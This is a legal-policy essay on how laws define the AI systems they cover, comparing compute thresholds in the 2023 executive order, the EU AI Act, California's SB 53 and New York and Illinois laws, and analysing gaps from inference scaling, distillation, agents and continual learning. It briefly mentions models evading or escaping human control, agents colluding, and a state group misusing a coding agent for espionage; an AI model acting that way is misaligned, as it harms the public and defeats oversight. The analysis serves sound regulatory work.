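Many lawmakers try to avoid these problems by drafting technology-neutral laws, which describe conduct or its effects without naming a device. Paul Ohm, a law professor, opposed this approach in *The Argument Against Technology-Neutral Surveillance Laws* (2010). A neutral law can automatically give police new surveillance powers as technology changes. A law that lets police use only one kind of surveillance loses its force instead, and Ohm sees this as an advantage because legislators must debate new powers before police get them.

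The federal law on pen registers, the devices that record dialed numbers, illustrates his concern. In 1986 Congress defined a pen register as a device attached to a telephone line. In 2001 it changed the definition to "a device or process" that records "dialing, routing, addressing, or signaling information", which also covers internet traffic. In copyright law, the phrase "device or process" helped the Court rule against Aereo and protect owners from a new service, but here it lets investigators collect new kinds of data with an order that is much easier to get than a warrant.

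Ohm's argument works only if police may not use a method until Congress permits it, but often they may use it until Congress restricts it. After *Smith v. Maryland*, the Constitution did not restrict the collection of dialed numbers, so the statute was the main limit on police. If its definition had left out the internet, police might have needed no order at all. Kerr made this point in 2003 in defense of the new wording. The 180-day rule is also a problem for Ohm's argument, because Congress did not replace it even after the technology changed completely.

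Lyria Bennett Moses, an Australian legal scholar, doubts that law simply lags behind technology. In *Recurring Dilemmas* (2007), she separates four problems: a new activity may need a new rule, people may be unsure how an existing rule applies, a rule may cover too much or too little, or the reason for a rule may have disappeared. These problems need different remedies. The FCC's AI voice ruling dealt with uncertainty, which an agency or court can resolve. The autodialer definition covers too little, at least in Duguid's view, and broader wording could have prevented that. The 180-day rule already named no device, so neutral wording would not have saved it. It failed because people began to use email differently.

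Broad wording also has drawbacks. People may be unable to tell what a vague law forbids, and courts strike down criminal laws too vague to give fair warning. Courts may also read broad words narrowly. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 makes it a crime to exceed one's "authorized access" to a computer of any kind. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), a police officer took money to look up a license plate in a police database that he was allowed to use only for work. The Supreme Court held that he had not broken this law, partly because the government's reading would have criminalized "a breathtaking amount of commonplace computer activity", such as reading the news on an office computer against an employer's rules.

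As a compromise, the video privacy law names a familiar technology, which gives businesses some warning, and adds "similar", which leaves room for successors. But courts sometimes read a general term more narrowly because of the examples beside it. In *Yates v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court overturned the conviction of a fisherman who had thrown undersized fish overboard to hide them from inspectors. Prosecutors had charged him under a law against destroying any "record, document, or tangible object". Four Justices reasoned that "record" and "document" limited "tangible object" to things used to store information. Justice Alito, who supplied the fifth vote, also relied on the neighboring words.

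## How AI safety laws define the systems they cover, 2023 to 2026

Legislators who write AI safety laws can name a technology or describe what it does, as could those who wrote the autodialer and video privacy laws. Most have done both. They describe the harm in general terms that would fit almost any future AI system, such as an incident that kills more than 50 people. But to decide which developers have duties, they use a threshold of training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. This threshold is a technology-tied definition, and the US laws do not cover a model below it, whatever the model can do.

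### The number in the 2023 executive order

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required developers of the most powerful models to report to the federal government. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, quotes the order's two definitions of a "dual-use foundation model". The first was mostly about capabilities. Among other conditions, a model had to perform well at tasks that seriously threatened security, or be easy to modify so that it would. These tasks included helping non-experts make biological weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws automatically, and evading human control.

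The order told the Commerce Department to set technical conditions for reporting. Until the department did so, a second definition covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations (100 trillion trillion), or more than 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences. President Trump revoked the order after taking office in January 2025. Later drafters kept the temporary 10^26 figure but left out the capability test that went with it.

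California's legislature tried to combine a compute threshold with a capability test in a 2024 bill, SB 1047. The version the state Senate passed in May covered a model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or with enough compute that people could reasonably expect it to match a 2024 model trained with that much. The second test would have covered later models that matched that performance with less compute. After critics said the bill would stifle innovation, the state Assembly replaced that test with a cost floor, so the bill covered a newly trained model only if its developer had used more than 10^26 operations and the compute had cost more than $100 million. As in Florida's autodialer law, changing "or" to "and" narrowed the definition. Computing gets cheaper over time, so the cost floor might have exempted more and more large models. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill.

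### The case for counting compute

*The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, an article first published in a George Washington University law journal, gives the main reasons for basing thresholds on training compute. Models trained with more compute generally perform better. Regulators can measure compute objectively, and developers can estimate it before training starts. Large amounts cost millions of dollars, so a high threshold exempts academics and small companies. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler made much the same case in a 2024 paper, *Training Compute Thresholds*, and recommended using compute as a first filter to decide which models to examine more closely.

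The best of these reasons is probably that developers can estimate compute in advance. Nobody can test a model's capabilities until the model exists, so a developer starting a training run could not be sure whether a law based on capabilities would apply. With a compute threshold, the developer can work out whether the law applies before paying for the run.

Supporters of compute thresholds accept that the thresholds are imperfect. Compute is a proxy for capabilities, which are a proxy for risk, and developers may learn to get the same capabilities with less compute. *The role of compute thresholds* therefore recommends that legislators also provide a way to update the threshold.

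Maldonado is more critical in *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, writing that there is "no strong technical basis" for the definitions now in use. She is right about the specific number, because the arguments above support counting compute but do not show that danger begins at 10^26 operations rather than at half or twice that. The threshold's clearest effect in 2023 was to exempt every model on the market.

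### The EU's rebuttable presumption

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in June 2024, regulates AI systems and the models inside them. *Article 3*, the European Commission's online copy of the Act's definitions, defines an *AI system* as a machine-based system that operates with some autonomy and "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" such as content or decisions. A *general-purpose AI model* is one that "displays significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of tasks. The definition includes a common training method, self-supervision on large amounts of data, only as an example, so a model trained another way can qualify. It excludes models that a developer uses only for research, development or prototyping before putting them on the market.

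The EU AI Act's strictest duties for models apply to those with *systemic risk*. One way a model can qualify is by having "high-impact capabilities", which under Article 3(64) means being at least as capable as the most advanced general-purpose models. Under Article 51, regulators presume that a model has these capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure. The developer can rebut the presumption by showing that the model is less capable than the most advanced ones.

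A model that crosses 10^25 falls into the class unless its developer rebuts the presumption, but the Commission can also designate a model below that threshold, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. It considers factors such as the model's size, training data, benchmark results and number of users. Under the 2023 order's placeholder, by contrast, a general-purpose model had to cross 10^26 to be covered.

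Article 3(64) of the EU AI Act compares each model with the best ones, so its standard rises as the field advances. A model that was among the best in 2024 would fall short of it now, even though its abilities have not changed. California's May 2024 draft instead fixed the standard at what a large model could do in 2024, so more models would have met it each year. The fixed standard makes more sense if the worry is that a model can help someone build a weapon, because that help stays just as useful after a better model comes out. The EU's moving standard suits a regulator who mainly wants to watch for abilities that nobody has seen before.

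Providers of systemic-risk models have had to assess and reduce those risks since August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on August 2, 2026. A week earlier, the EU had amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* describes the omnibus as a set of targeted changes, including later deadlines for the separate category of high-risk systems. The omnibus did not change the 10^25 threshold. According to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*, it gave the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees these models, sole responsibility for AI systems that a provider builds on its own model.

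### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, uses the executive order's threshold of 10^26 operations. The statute, which Counsel Stack reproduces, defines a *frontier model* as a foundation model trained with more than that amount. A foundation model must be designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks, so a model built only for biology falls outside the law. The legislature did not copy the order's lower threshold for biological data.

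SB 53 imposes its duties on developers. A company becomes a *frontier developer* when it begins training a model on which it intends to use enough compute to meet the law's threshold. The strictest rules, including the duty to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, apply only to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, began with a different definition. According to Maldonado, it had a similar compute threshold but also required compute costs above $100 million, and it expressly covered distilled models, which developers train on a larger model's outputs. Amendments in March 2026 removed both provisions and adopted California's language. Removing the cost requirement broadened the law, while removing distilled models narrowed it, so the legislature seems to have cared most about matching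 California. The amended law takes effect on January 1, 2027.

Illinois followed with SB 315, which passed nearly unanimously in May 2026 (CBS News, *Pritzker signs new Illinois law creating accountability for artificial intelligence developers*) and has the same compute threshold. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls its definition of catastrophic risk "virtually identical" to those in the other two states. It covers a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: helping someone with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or fraud without supervision, or escaping its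 developer's or user's control.

These laws cover any developer whose models people in the three states can use. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* concludes that they therefore cover effectively every major frontier developer in the world. Because the states' definitions match, compliance is cheaper for those companies, but a model outside one state's definition is also outside the other two.

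### Federal bills and preemption

Congress has not passed a comparable law. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, with the same compute threshold as California's law. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* reports that the draft would have blocked, for three years, state laws that specifically regulate AI model development.

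The sponsors developed part of that draft into a separate bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), and introduced it in July. It applies to the same models but sorts developers by spending as well as revenue. A "large" developer has had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the previous three years. A "very large" one has had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion. Very large developers must hire a licensed outside organization to assess their safety practices.

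The federal bill's spending test covers some companies that California's strictest rules do not, such as a heavily funded laboratory with $100 million in yearly revenue. But a laboratory that spends billions and sells nothing would fall outside the stricter tiers of both the federal bill and California's law, because both require revenue.

The bill would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development or use of a frontier model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. This power also depends on the compute threshold, so the Secretary could not use the bill to stop a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations, even if people began using the model to help make weapons.

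The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names the California, New York and Illinois laws as the targets of the bill's preemption clause, which would override certain state rules and bar states from imposing new duties on developers for transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reporting. Trahan has since changed her position. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) reports that her November summary calls for "floor preemption", under which stricter state laws would survive. Democrats take control of the House in January 2027, when unfinished bills lapse and their sponsors must reintroduce them.

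*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported in September that senators were working on a different draft, which would impose a duty of care on AI companies and override state AI laws.

The Trump administration has tried to limit state AI laws without waiting for Congress. In December 2025 the president ordered the Justice Department to form a task force that would challenge them in court. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement saying that federal law implicitly overrides laws like Colorado's AI Act where the two conflict. The privacy group EPIC responds that neither the president nor the commission has the authority to cancel state laws. EPIC's position is strong, because an executive order cannot repeal a state statute, and since *Loper Bright* judges no longer have to accept an agency's reading of the law it administers.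 As of December 2026, no federal statute overrides the three frontier laws.

### What each law counts

The table compares the EU's Act, California's law and the federal bill. New York and Illinois now use California's compute threshold.

| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | FRONTIER Act (not enacted) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | 10^25, rebuttable | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| What counts as training compute | All work meant to improve the model before deployment, including making synthetic data | The original training run and later modifications | The original training run and later modifications |
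| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Count | Count | Count |
| Distilled models | The larger model's compute counts, under Commission guidelines | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Who has the duty | The model's provider, with separate rules for AI systems | The developer, with more duties above $500 million in revenue | The developer, with more duties at higher revenue and spending |
| Who may update the threshold | The Commission | The legislature | A Commerce Department official, who may only raise it |

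*The role of compute thresholds* notes that training compute has no agreed standard of measurement, and that most estimates count only the final run of pre-training, which is the first and usually largest stage of training. All three texts in the table also count the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that developers use to improve a model after pre-training. A developer therefore cannot stay under the threshold by stopping pre-training early and doing the rest of the training later.

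The definitions are less clear when one company modifies another's model. Suppose a startup downloads a model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations and fine-tunes it using little compute. The result is a frontier model under California's definition, because the original training run counts. But a frontier developer is someone who "has used, or intends to use" that much compute on the model, and the startup itself used far less. On the most natural reading, the startup therefore has no duties as a frontier developer.

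Distilled models raise a similar problem. Under the Commission's guidelines, a developer that distills a large model must count the compute used to create the original, according to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025). The guidelines do not bind the EU's courts, which could read the Act differently.

In California, a regulator could argue that distillation is a way of modifying the larger model, so the larger model's compute should count. A developer would answer that the smaller model is new and has its own training run. In New York, the developer could also point out that the legislature once expressly covered distilled models and then removed the words. Courts often treat such a deletion as a sign that legislators did not want what the deleted words provided, although New York's legislators may only have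 wanted to match California.

The laws also differ on models that a company never releases. The EU's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models in research or development that have not yet reached the market. The FRONTIER Act would require a large developer to cover decisions about internal use in its framework and to report catastrophic risks from that use. The American approach is better suited to laboratories that do not release their strongest models.

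### Who may change the threshold?

The EU's AI Act has the most flexible procedure on paper. Article 51 requires the Commission to change the threshold when necessary to "reflect the state of the art", and lists algorithmic improvements and more efficient hardware as reasons for a change. The Commission makes these changes through *delegated acts*, which are rules the legislature has empowered it to make.

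As of late November 2026, the Commission had not changed the threshold from 10^25. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that the Commission planned to brief governments in September 2025, and that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that the Commission had still not committed to an update in April 2026. It is unclear whether the Commission has ever used its separate power to designate a model.

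California's procedure is slower. The state's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year and recommend changes, but only the legislature can make them. The first review is due by January 1, 2027, so the procedure has not yet had a real test. The legislature might not act on a recommendation, just as Congress did not change the 180-day email rule even though almost everyone agreed it was obsolete.

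The FRONTIER Act would require a new Under Secretary of Commerce to review the thresholds at least every two years. The official would have to choose the level that best covers models posing catastrophic risk, "taking into account advances in algorithmic and hardware efficiency". But the bill would only let the official raise the thresholds, so if developers learned to build dangerous models with less compute, the official could not lower a threshold to cover them.

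A reasonable argument for this limit is that small developers could plan their work knowing that no official can extend the law to them, and elected legislators would have to decide whether to cover more companies. But Congress would then have to fix the error that supporters of compute thresholds worry about most, which is that the threshold will come to cover too little.

Crowell & Moring reports that the executive order creating the federal government's voluntary program for frontier models states no compute threshold and lets the director of the National Security Agency set one. The director can adjust the threshold quickly, but a company that dislikes the result can decline to take part.

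### How many models the laws cover

No model on the market had crossed the threshold of 10^26 operations when President Biden signed his order in October 2023. Maldonado writes that the first was Grok 3, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in February 2025. She cites Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the compute used in notable models, which projects that about 30 models will have crossed that threshold by 2027 and over 200 by 2030. Crowell & Moring counted "only a handful" in 2026. These counts are partly guesswork, because many developers do not publish how much compute they use.

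The lower European threshold covers more models. Bertuzzi reported in April 2026 that tens of models were likely to cross it in the coming months. *The role of compute thresholds* reports that training compute for notable models grew by a factor of four to five each year from 2010 to May 2024. At that rate, leading developers would go from 10^25 to 10^26 in about a year and a half, so the tenfold gap between the European and American thresholds is smaller in practice than it looks.

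Maldonado thinks this growth defeats the purpose of the laws, because legislators meant to cover a few exceptional models and the laws will soon cover a couple of hundred. She wants Congress to have the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation develop a definition based on dangerous capabilities and update it regularly.

Her figures overstate the burden because they count models rather than companies. Developers often release new models, and a company that already has a safety framework will do much less work to cover its fifth model than its first. In California, a developer with less than $500 million in revenue also avoids the strictest duties, however many models it trains.

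Evidence that models just above the threshold are harmless would be a better reason to raise it than growth in the number of models covered. If a model trained with 10^26 operations was dangerous enough to regulate when only one company could build it, it is still dangerous when fifty companies can, unless defenses have improved. Developers and regulators will know more about the danger after a few years of testing and incident reports, and the current laws will produce some of those reports.

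## Whether those definitions reach new architectures and agents

None of the frontier AI laws defines its models by the transformer, the neural network design behind today's language models, so a developer could not escape them just by inventing a new design. The laws do rest on the assumption that the amount of computation used in training largely determines what the finished system can do. When developers or their customers improve a system in other ways, a compute threshold can fail to cover it, much as the autodialer definition in *Duguid* did not cover software that dialed from a list.

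### Gains that do not come from a better model

*Position* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026) calls these improvements non-model gains and describes three main kinds. Nine of its eleven authors work at Google DeepMind, which would share its responsibilities with other companies if lawmakers followed the paper's advice.

*Inference gains* come from letting a model compute for longer when it answers, for example by reasoning at length or trying many answers and keeping the best. Qwen3-4B, a small open model, performed about as well as OpenAI's larger reasoning model o3-mini with one such technique. DeepSeek-V3.2 beat Google's generally stronger Gemini 3 on several benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens, the word fragments a model reads and writes.

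*Systems gains* come from the software around the model, such as tools, elaborate instructions or several copies working together. Google's Big Sleep, which gave a language model a code browser and a debugger, was the first agent of its kind to find a previously unknown security flaw. In the fall of 2025, a Chinese state-sponsored group built a complex system around Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, and used it for espionage.

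*Asset gains* come from restricted data, expertise or equipment that the model's developer did not have when testing it, such as a government's list of undisclosed software flaws. These gains have the least evidence, because outsiders cannot test a model with secret assets. Goemans and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which specialized data improved performance as much as a 1,000-fold increase in pre-training would have, but the study does not show that governments hold such data.

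Legal thresholds miss all three kinds of gain because none of them adds to training compute. Counting operations can also understate the effect of training itself. In a 2025 article written with Google DeepMind staff, Epoch AI compared OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1, which was probably the same model with extra training in reasoning. GPT-4o scored 48% on a set of hard science questions, and o1 scored 77%. The extra training probably took less than a tenth of the compute used to pre-train GPT-4o, so it would barely change the total a regulator sees.

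### How much inference compute can replace training compute?

Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times more inference compute can usually replace a roughly 100-fold increase in training compute. By their figures, a model trained efficiently with 10^24 operations normally uses about 10^11 operations per request. If its operator raises that to between 10^13 and 10^14, the model could approach the performance of one trained with 10^26. Its training compute would still be a tenth of the European threshold and a hundredth of the American one.

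(The paper's own example contains a slip. It describes an increase from 10^11 to 10^15 operations as three factors of ten, but it is four.)

The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord uses a wider range in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (2025), writing that ten times more inference compute can improve performance as much as 3 to 10 times more pre-training would. The table applies both estimates to the same model, assuming that Ord's rate holds at every step.

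| Increase in inference compute | Equivalent training compute, Pistillo and Villalobos | Equivalent training compute, Ord's rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 times | About 10^26 | 9 × 10^24 to 10^26 |
| 1,000 times | About 10^26 | 3 × 10^25 to 10^27 |
| 10,000 times | Little further gain, except in math and coding | 8 × 10^25 to 10^28, unless performance levels off |

The two estimates overlap, but this is weak confirmation because both come from one 2023 study that Villalobos co-wrote at Epoch AI. The study predates reasoning models, which developers train to make use of longer inference. It found that gains usually level off after inference compute increases 100 to 1,000 times. In math and coding, however, 100,000 to a million times more inference compute could replace a 1,000- to 10,000-fold increase in training compute.

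The computation needed for each request is another limit. In the example, the operator saves about 10^26 operations in training but uses about 10^14 on each request, so it uses less computation overall until it has served roughly a trillion requests. A very popular chatbot might eventually reach that number, which gives its developer a reason to train a larger model instead. Someone who needs a few hard tasks done, such as finding flaws in one company's software, would never reach it. Ord makes a similar point about people seeking help with chemical or biological weapons.

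More recent evidence also suggests that longer inference can replace some training compute, but it doesn't give a better estimate of how much. Caparelli Piochi's 2026 conference poster, *The Inference Gap*, notes that DeepSeek trained its R1 model with about 3.5 × 10^24 operations and that R1 matched the reported performance of OpenAI's o1. But DeepSeek had also trained R1 to reason, so the result reflects both better training and longer inference. The poster also reports that small models given more inference time can outperform models 14 times larger. If developers increase training data in proportion to model size, a model 14 times larger takes about 200 times as much compute to train, which is close to the older estimate.

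### A small model with a large inference budget

California's SB 53 covers foundation models "trained using" more than 10^26 operations. On a narrow reading, the law does not cover the small model in the example, because answering questions is not training.

A regulator who wanted a broader reading could point to the words "other material modifications", whose compute the law also counts, and to the legislature's stated wish that the law track the frontier of AI research. But running a model for longer does not modify it. According to the law's text in AGORA's database entry *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), legislators also found that models "behind the frontier may pose significant catastrophic risk" in the future and might require more legislation then. A California State Assembly analysis lists the exclusion of models below the threshold among the changes made to meet opponents'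 concerns. A court that stretched the definition would undo a choice the legislature made knowingly.

The EU's presumption depends on training compute, so it does not cover the model either. But Article 51 of the AI Act also covers any general-purpose model with capabilities that match those of the most advanced models, however its developer achieved them. The European Commission says in its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) that a model enters the strictest class as soon as it has such capabilities, even if nobody has designated it.

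That reading would be hard to enforce on its own, because the guidelines left the tests for such capabilities to later rules. The Commission's power to designate a model is therefore more likely to decide the case. The provider of a designated model has duties only once the Commission informs it, so those duties would not cover any earlier harm.

### A distilled model

Distillation can greatly reduce training compute. Epoch AI's example is DistilBERT, an early language model that kept 97% of the capabilities of the larger model it was distilled from and took 3% as much compute to train. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that developers can cut training compute by a factor of up to about ten. They warn that a company could train a large model, keep it private, and sell only a distilled version that stays below the threshold.

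Under the annex to the European Commission's guidelines, a company that trains a model on private data generated by another model must count the compute used to generate the data but not the compute used to train the other model. Technology's Legal Edge reported the opposite, but the annex expressly lists the training of a "parent" model among the things providers need not count. Suppose a company trains a large model with 5 × 10^25 operations, spends 10^24 generating private training data with it, and spends 4 × 10^24 training a smaller model on that data. The smaller model's total is 5 × 10^24, half the European threshold.

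If one company makes both models, the Commission could read the guidelines more broadly and argue that the smaller model is a later stage of the larger one and already belongs to the strictest class. The guidelines treat everything a provider develops from one large pre-training run as the same model, and they mention distillation as a technique that makes models hard to tell apart. The argument is much weaker if the smaller model's developer only bought the larger model's outputs from another company.

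Whether California's law covers a model trained on another model's outputs depends on the phrase "material modifications the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". On its natural reading, the phrase excludes such a model, because the company training it has not modified the earlier one. New York's law covered some of these "distilled" models until the legislature removed the provision. According to JD Supra, the provision applied when a developer used a larger frontier model, "or the output therefrom", to train a smaller one with similar capabilities, if the compute cost more than $5 million.

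A company that trains a model using more than 10^26 operations is a frontier developer in California, even if it never releases that model. If the company is large enough, it must manage the risks of using the model internally. But it does not have to publish a transparency report for a distilled model below the threshold, and the law encourages but does not require it to report safety incidents involving such a model.

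### An agent that another company builds

Suppose a startup takes a model trained with 5 × 10^24 operations and turns it into a hacking agent by adding tools, memory and instructions. SB 53 imposes no duties on anyone in this case, because the model is not a frontier model. The legislature considered combinations of models and other software, but only to exclude harms to which a frontier model "did not materially contribute".

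The vetoed SB 1047 had broader language. According to another California State Assembly analysis, one version defined a post-training modification as a change to a model's capabilities "by any means". But that definition applied only to changes to models the bill already covered, so it would not have reached this startup.

The European Commission explains in *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* that agents are not a separate legal category, but that the definitions of AI systems and general-purpose models are sufficient to cover them. It calls these views preliminary. The law firm ECIJA reported the guidance in May in *European Commission confirms that AI brokers are subject to RIA* (2026). A month earlier, the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, had said that the Act covers agents "mainly" as general-purpose AI systems, according to Bertuzzi's *AI agents covered by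 EU rules 'mainly' as general-purpose AI systems* (2026).

The startup's agent therefore must not manipulate people in prohibited ways and must tell people they are dealing with AI. AAIF's *The EU AI Act and the new rules for building AI agents*, a guide for companies, notes that the duty to tell people does not apply to an agent that talks only to other machines. Stricter rules for high-risk systems start in December 2027 or August 2028, and whether they apply to the agent will depend on its purpose. None of these rules matches the duties for models with systemic risk, whose providers must test for dangerous capabilities and protect the model from theft.

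The startup would have those duties only if the Commission treated it as the provider of a new model. One test in the guidelines is whether a modification significantly changes a model's "generality, capabilities, or systemic risk". A good set of tools can do that, so a broad reading would cover the startup. But the guidelines also set a numerical test of whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute, and adding tools uses none. The Commission could depart from this numerical test, which it calls indicative, but it tells companies in its *General FAQ* that modifiers become providers only in exceptional cases.

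The one-third rule leaves a gap even for ordinary training. If another company had trained a model with 9 × 10^24 operations and the startup fine-tuned it with 2 × 10^24, the total would be 1.1 × 10^25, above the European threshold. But the startup would not become a provider, because it used less than a third of the operations used to train the original model. The Commission would not normally count the fine-tuning as part of the original company's model either, because that company did not do it. Under the indicative test, neither company would have the duties that a single company would have for the same model.

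The Commission can also designate the underlying model, and it says a model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive. The strictest duties would then fall on the company that trained the model, even though the startup made it dangerous. Different authorities might also supervise the two companies. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, its AI Office enforces the transparency rules and prohibitions when one company provides both the model and the system. National authorities generally enforce them when another company provides the system.

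### A model that keeps learning after release

Most language models stop learning when their developers release them, partly because training on new tasks tends to make them worse at old ones. If researchers solve that problem, a model that was safe when its developer tested it could become unsafe through ordinary use, or because someone deliberately feeds it bad data.

California's definition handles the simplest version of this well because it counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning by the developer. If a developer releases a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations and updates it every week with another 10^24, the model becomes a frontier model in the eleventh week. But if each customer's copy learns separately from that customer's data, it is doubtful that "the developer" is the one modifying it.

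An agent can also learn by writing notes to itself in a file, which leaves the model's parameters unchanged. A court could call this a material modification, but that ruling would make no practical difference because writing notes takes almost no compute.

In the EU, the Commission tells providers to monitor their compute "throughout the model's entire lifecycle". A provider could argue that only compute used before deployment counts, because recital 111, one of the explanatory statements at the start of the Act, describes training compute as covering work to improve a model "prior to deployment". The Commission has the better argument, because Article 51 itself refers to the "cumulative" computation used for training and sets no end date.

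California requires a developer to publish a new transparency report when it deploys a "substantially modified" version of a frontier model. Large developers set their own criteria for what counts as substantial. A model that changes slightly every day might never meet those criteria on any one day, even if it is very different after a year.

### A team of many agents

A company might run thousands of agents on one small model. Running more copies does not increase training compute, so on a narrow reading the whole group is as far below the threshold as a single agent. Caparelli Piochi warns that total inference compute can far exceed training compute. This could be true of a large service over time, but probably not of one task. At 10^14 operations per request, it would take ten billion requests to match the training compute of a model trained with 10^24 operations.

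A California regulator would have a somewhat better argument for covering a team that combines several models. SB 53 defines an AI "model" as an "engineered or machine-based system", which could describe a whole team. If the team used three models, each trained with 5 × 10^25 operations, their combined training compute would exceed the threshold. But the law counts compute from "the original training run", which suggests one model with one training history, and a court would probably read it that way.

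*Aereo*, the television antenna case, is the best precedent for judging an arrangement as a whole, but the Court relied on Congress's earlier decision to cover cable television. California's legislature has made no similar decision about teams of agents.

European law can treat a team of agents as one AI system if one company offers it as a product. The law works less well when agents from different companies meet online. These agents may conflict or collude in ways that no test of a single model would reveal, and each company is responsible only for its own agent. Hacker and Holweg argue in *A pragmatic approach to regulating AI agents* that oversight should move to the "orchestration layer", where agents are coordinated. That would help with a company's own team, but agents that meet by chance may have no coordinator.

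Courts have had little opportunity to settle any of these cases, because the laws are so new.

### Developers who set their own thresholds

In practice, developers are usually the first to decide whether a rule applies to them, and California lets them set an important definition themselves. Large frontier developers must publish the thresholds they use to judge whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, and must comply with their own frameworks.

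Suppose a developer's framework requires stricter precautions once a model can give a novice substantial help with a biological weapon. The developer decides which tests to run and how much help counts as substantial. Like the agencies that bought location data, the developer is interpreting a rule that restrains it, usually with no one arguing the other side.

The developer can also change the threshold, because California's law does not set it. Large developers must review their frameworks at least once a year and, if they make a material change, publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. A developer could therefore raise a threshold that its next model was about to cross, as long as it explained why.

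SB 53 bars developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but it exempts statements that are reasonable and made in good faith. A regulator would therefore find it hard to prove a violation when the dispute is over how to read a test result. Outsiders may also be unable to check the developer's judgment, because the law allows redactions in published documents to protect interests such as trade secrets, cybersecurity and public safety. Developers must describe what they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years.

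### Proposals for more durable definitions

Many critics would define covered models by their capabilities, which would remove the risk that compute stops being a good guide to what a model can do. But nobody can test a model before it exists, and *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* points out that good tests are hard to design. Longer inference makes testing harder still, because the same model may cross a danger threshold with one inference budget and not with another. Caparelli Piochi proposes that providers declare the largest inference budget they allow and test for dangerous capabilities at that level. This could work for a company that runs its own model, but the developer of a downloadable model cannot control how much computing power its users buy.

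The EU could adopt a capability test under its existing law, but California would need a new statute, as Ord notes. When California's Department of Technology recommends changes to the definitions, it must consider whether developers can tell before training whether the law will cover them, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. Compute meets both criteria better than any capability test.

Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed in 2025 that governments regulate the companies that build frontier AI instead of individual models. A company's duties would then apply however it improved its systems, including through distillation or longer inference. California already does some of this by tying its strictest rules to revenue. According to Goemans and colleagues, entity-based rules work poorly for open-weight models and for systems with many contributors. Licensing could also protect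 established companies from competition. In the startup example, a rule for the largest developers would not cover the startup and might not cover the company that trained its model.

Rules for systems and agents would put duties on whoever adds the dangerous capability. They could require companies to test powerful coding or hacking agents, limit what agents may access, and give each one an identifier so others can trace its actions. It would be hard to find the few systems that need such rules among the huge number that do not. Cloud companies might notice customers who use unusual amounts of inference compute, but monitoring them raises serious privacy problems. Heavy use may also become too common to stand out.

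A regulator could instead keep an imperfect threshold up to date, but the history of US export controls on supercomputers is discouraging. In the 1990s, officials defined a supercomputer by how many millions of theoretical operations it could perform per second. Ordinary computers soon reached the threshold, and the Clinton administration had to raise it repeatedly. The measure itself eventually became obsolete, and for several years the controls were ineffective at best.

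US agencies also change rules slowly. They usually have to publish a proposal and respond to public comments, which can take months or years. Since *Loper Bright*, an agency that wants to redefine a term also needs clear authority from Congress. A law that lets an agency change only the amount of compute might not let it start counting something else, such as inference. California's legislature considered letting the attorney general adjust which developers SB 53 covers, but removed that provision.

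Legislators can also write clauses against circumvention, as New York did for distillation. Pistillo and Villalobos propose counting fine-tuning once it exceeds 15% of the original training compute, lowering the threshold about tenfold for distilled models, and adding inference compute above the normal level to a model's total, converted into training compute. Each clause would close a known gap, but the longer definition would still be tied to specific techniques, and developers could switch to one it doesn't list. A general clause like SB 1047's "by any means" avoids this problem, but a company might not know before training whether it applied.

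Of these approaches, the European combination of a compute threshold and a power to designate models handles small and distilled models best. A company can usually predict whether the threshold applies, and the regulator can still act when a model below the threshold is just as capable. But the power only helps if the Commission notices the model and is willing to designate it.

### The case that base models still matter most

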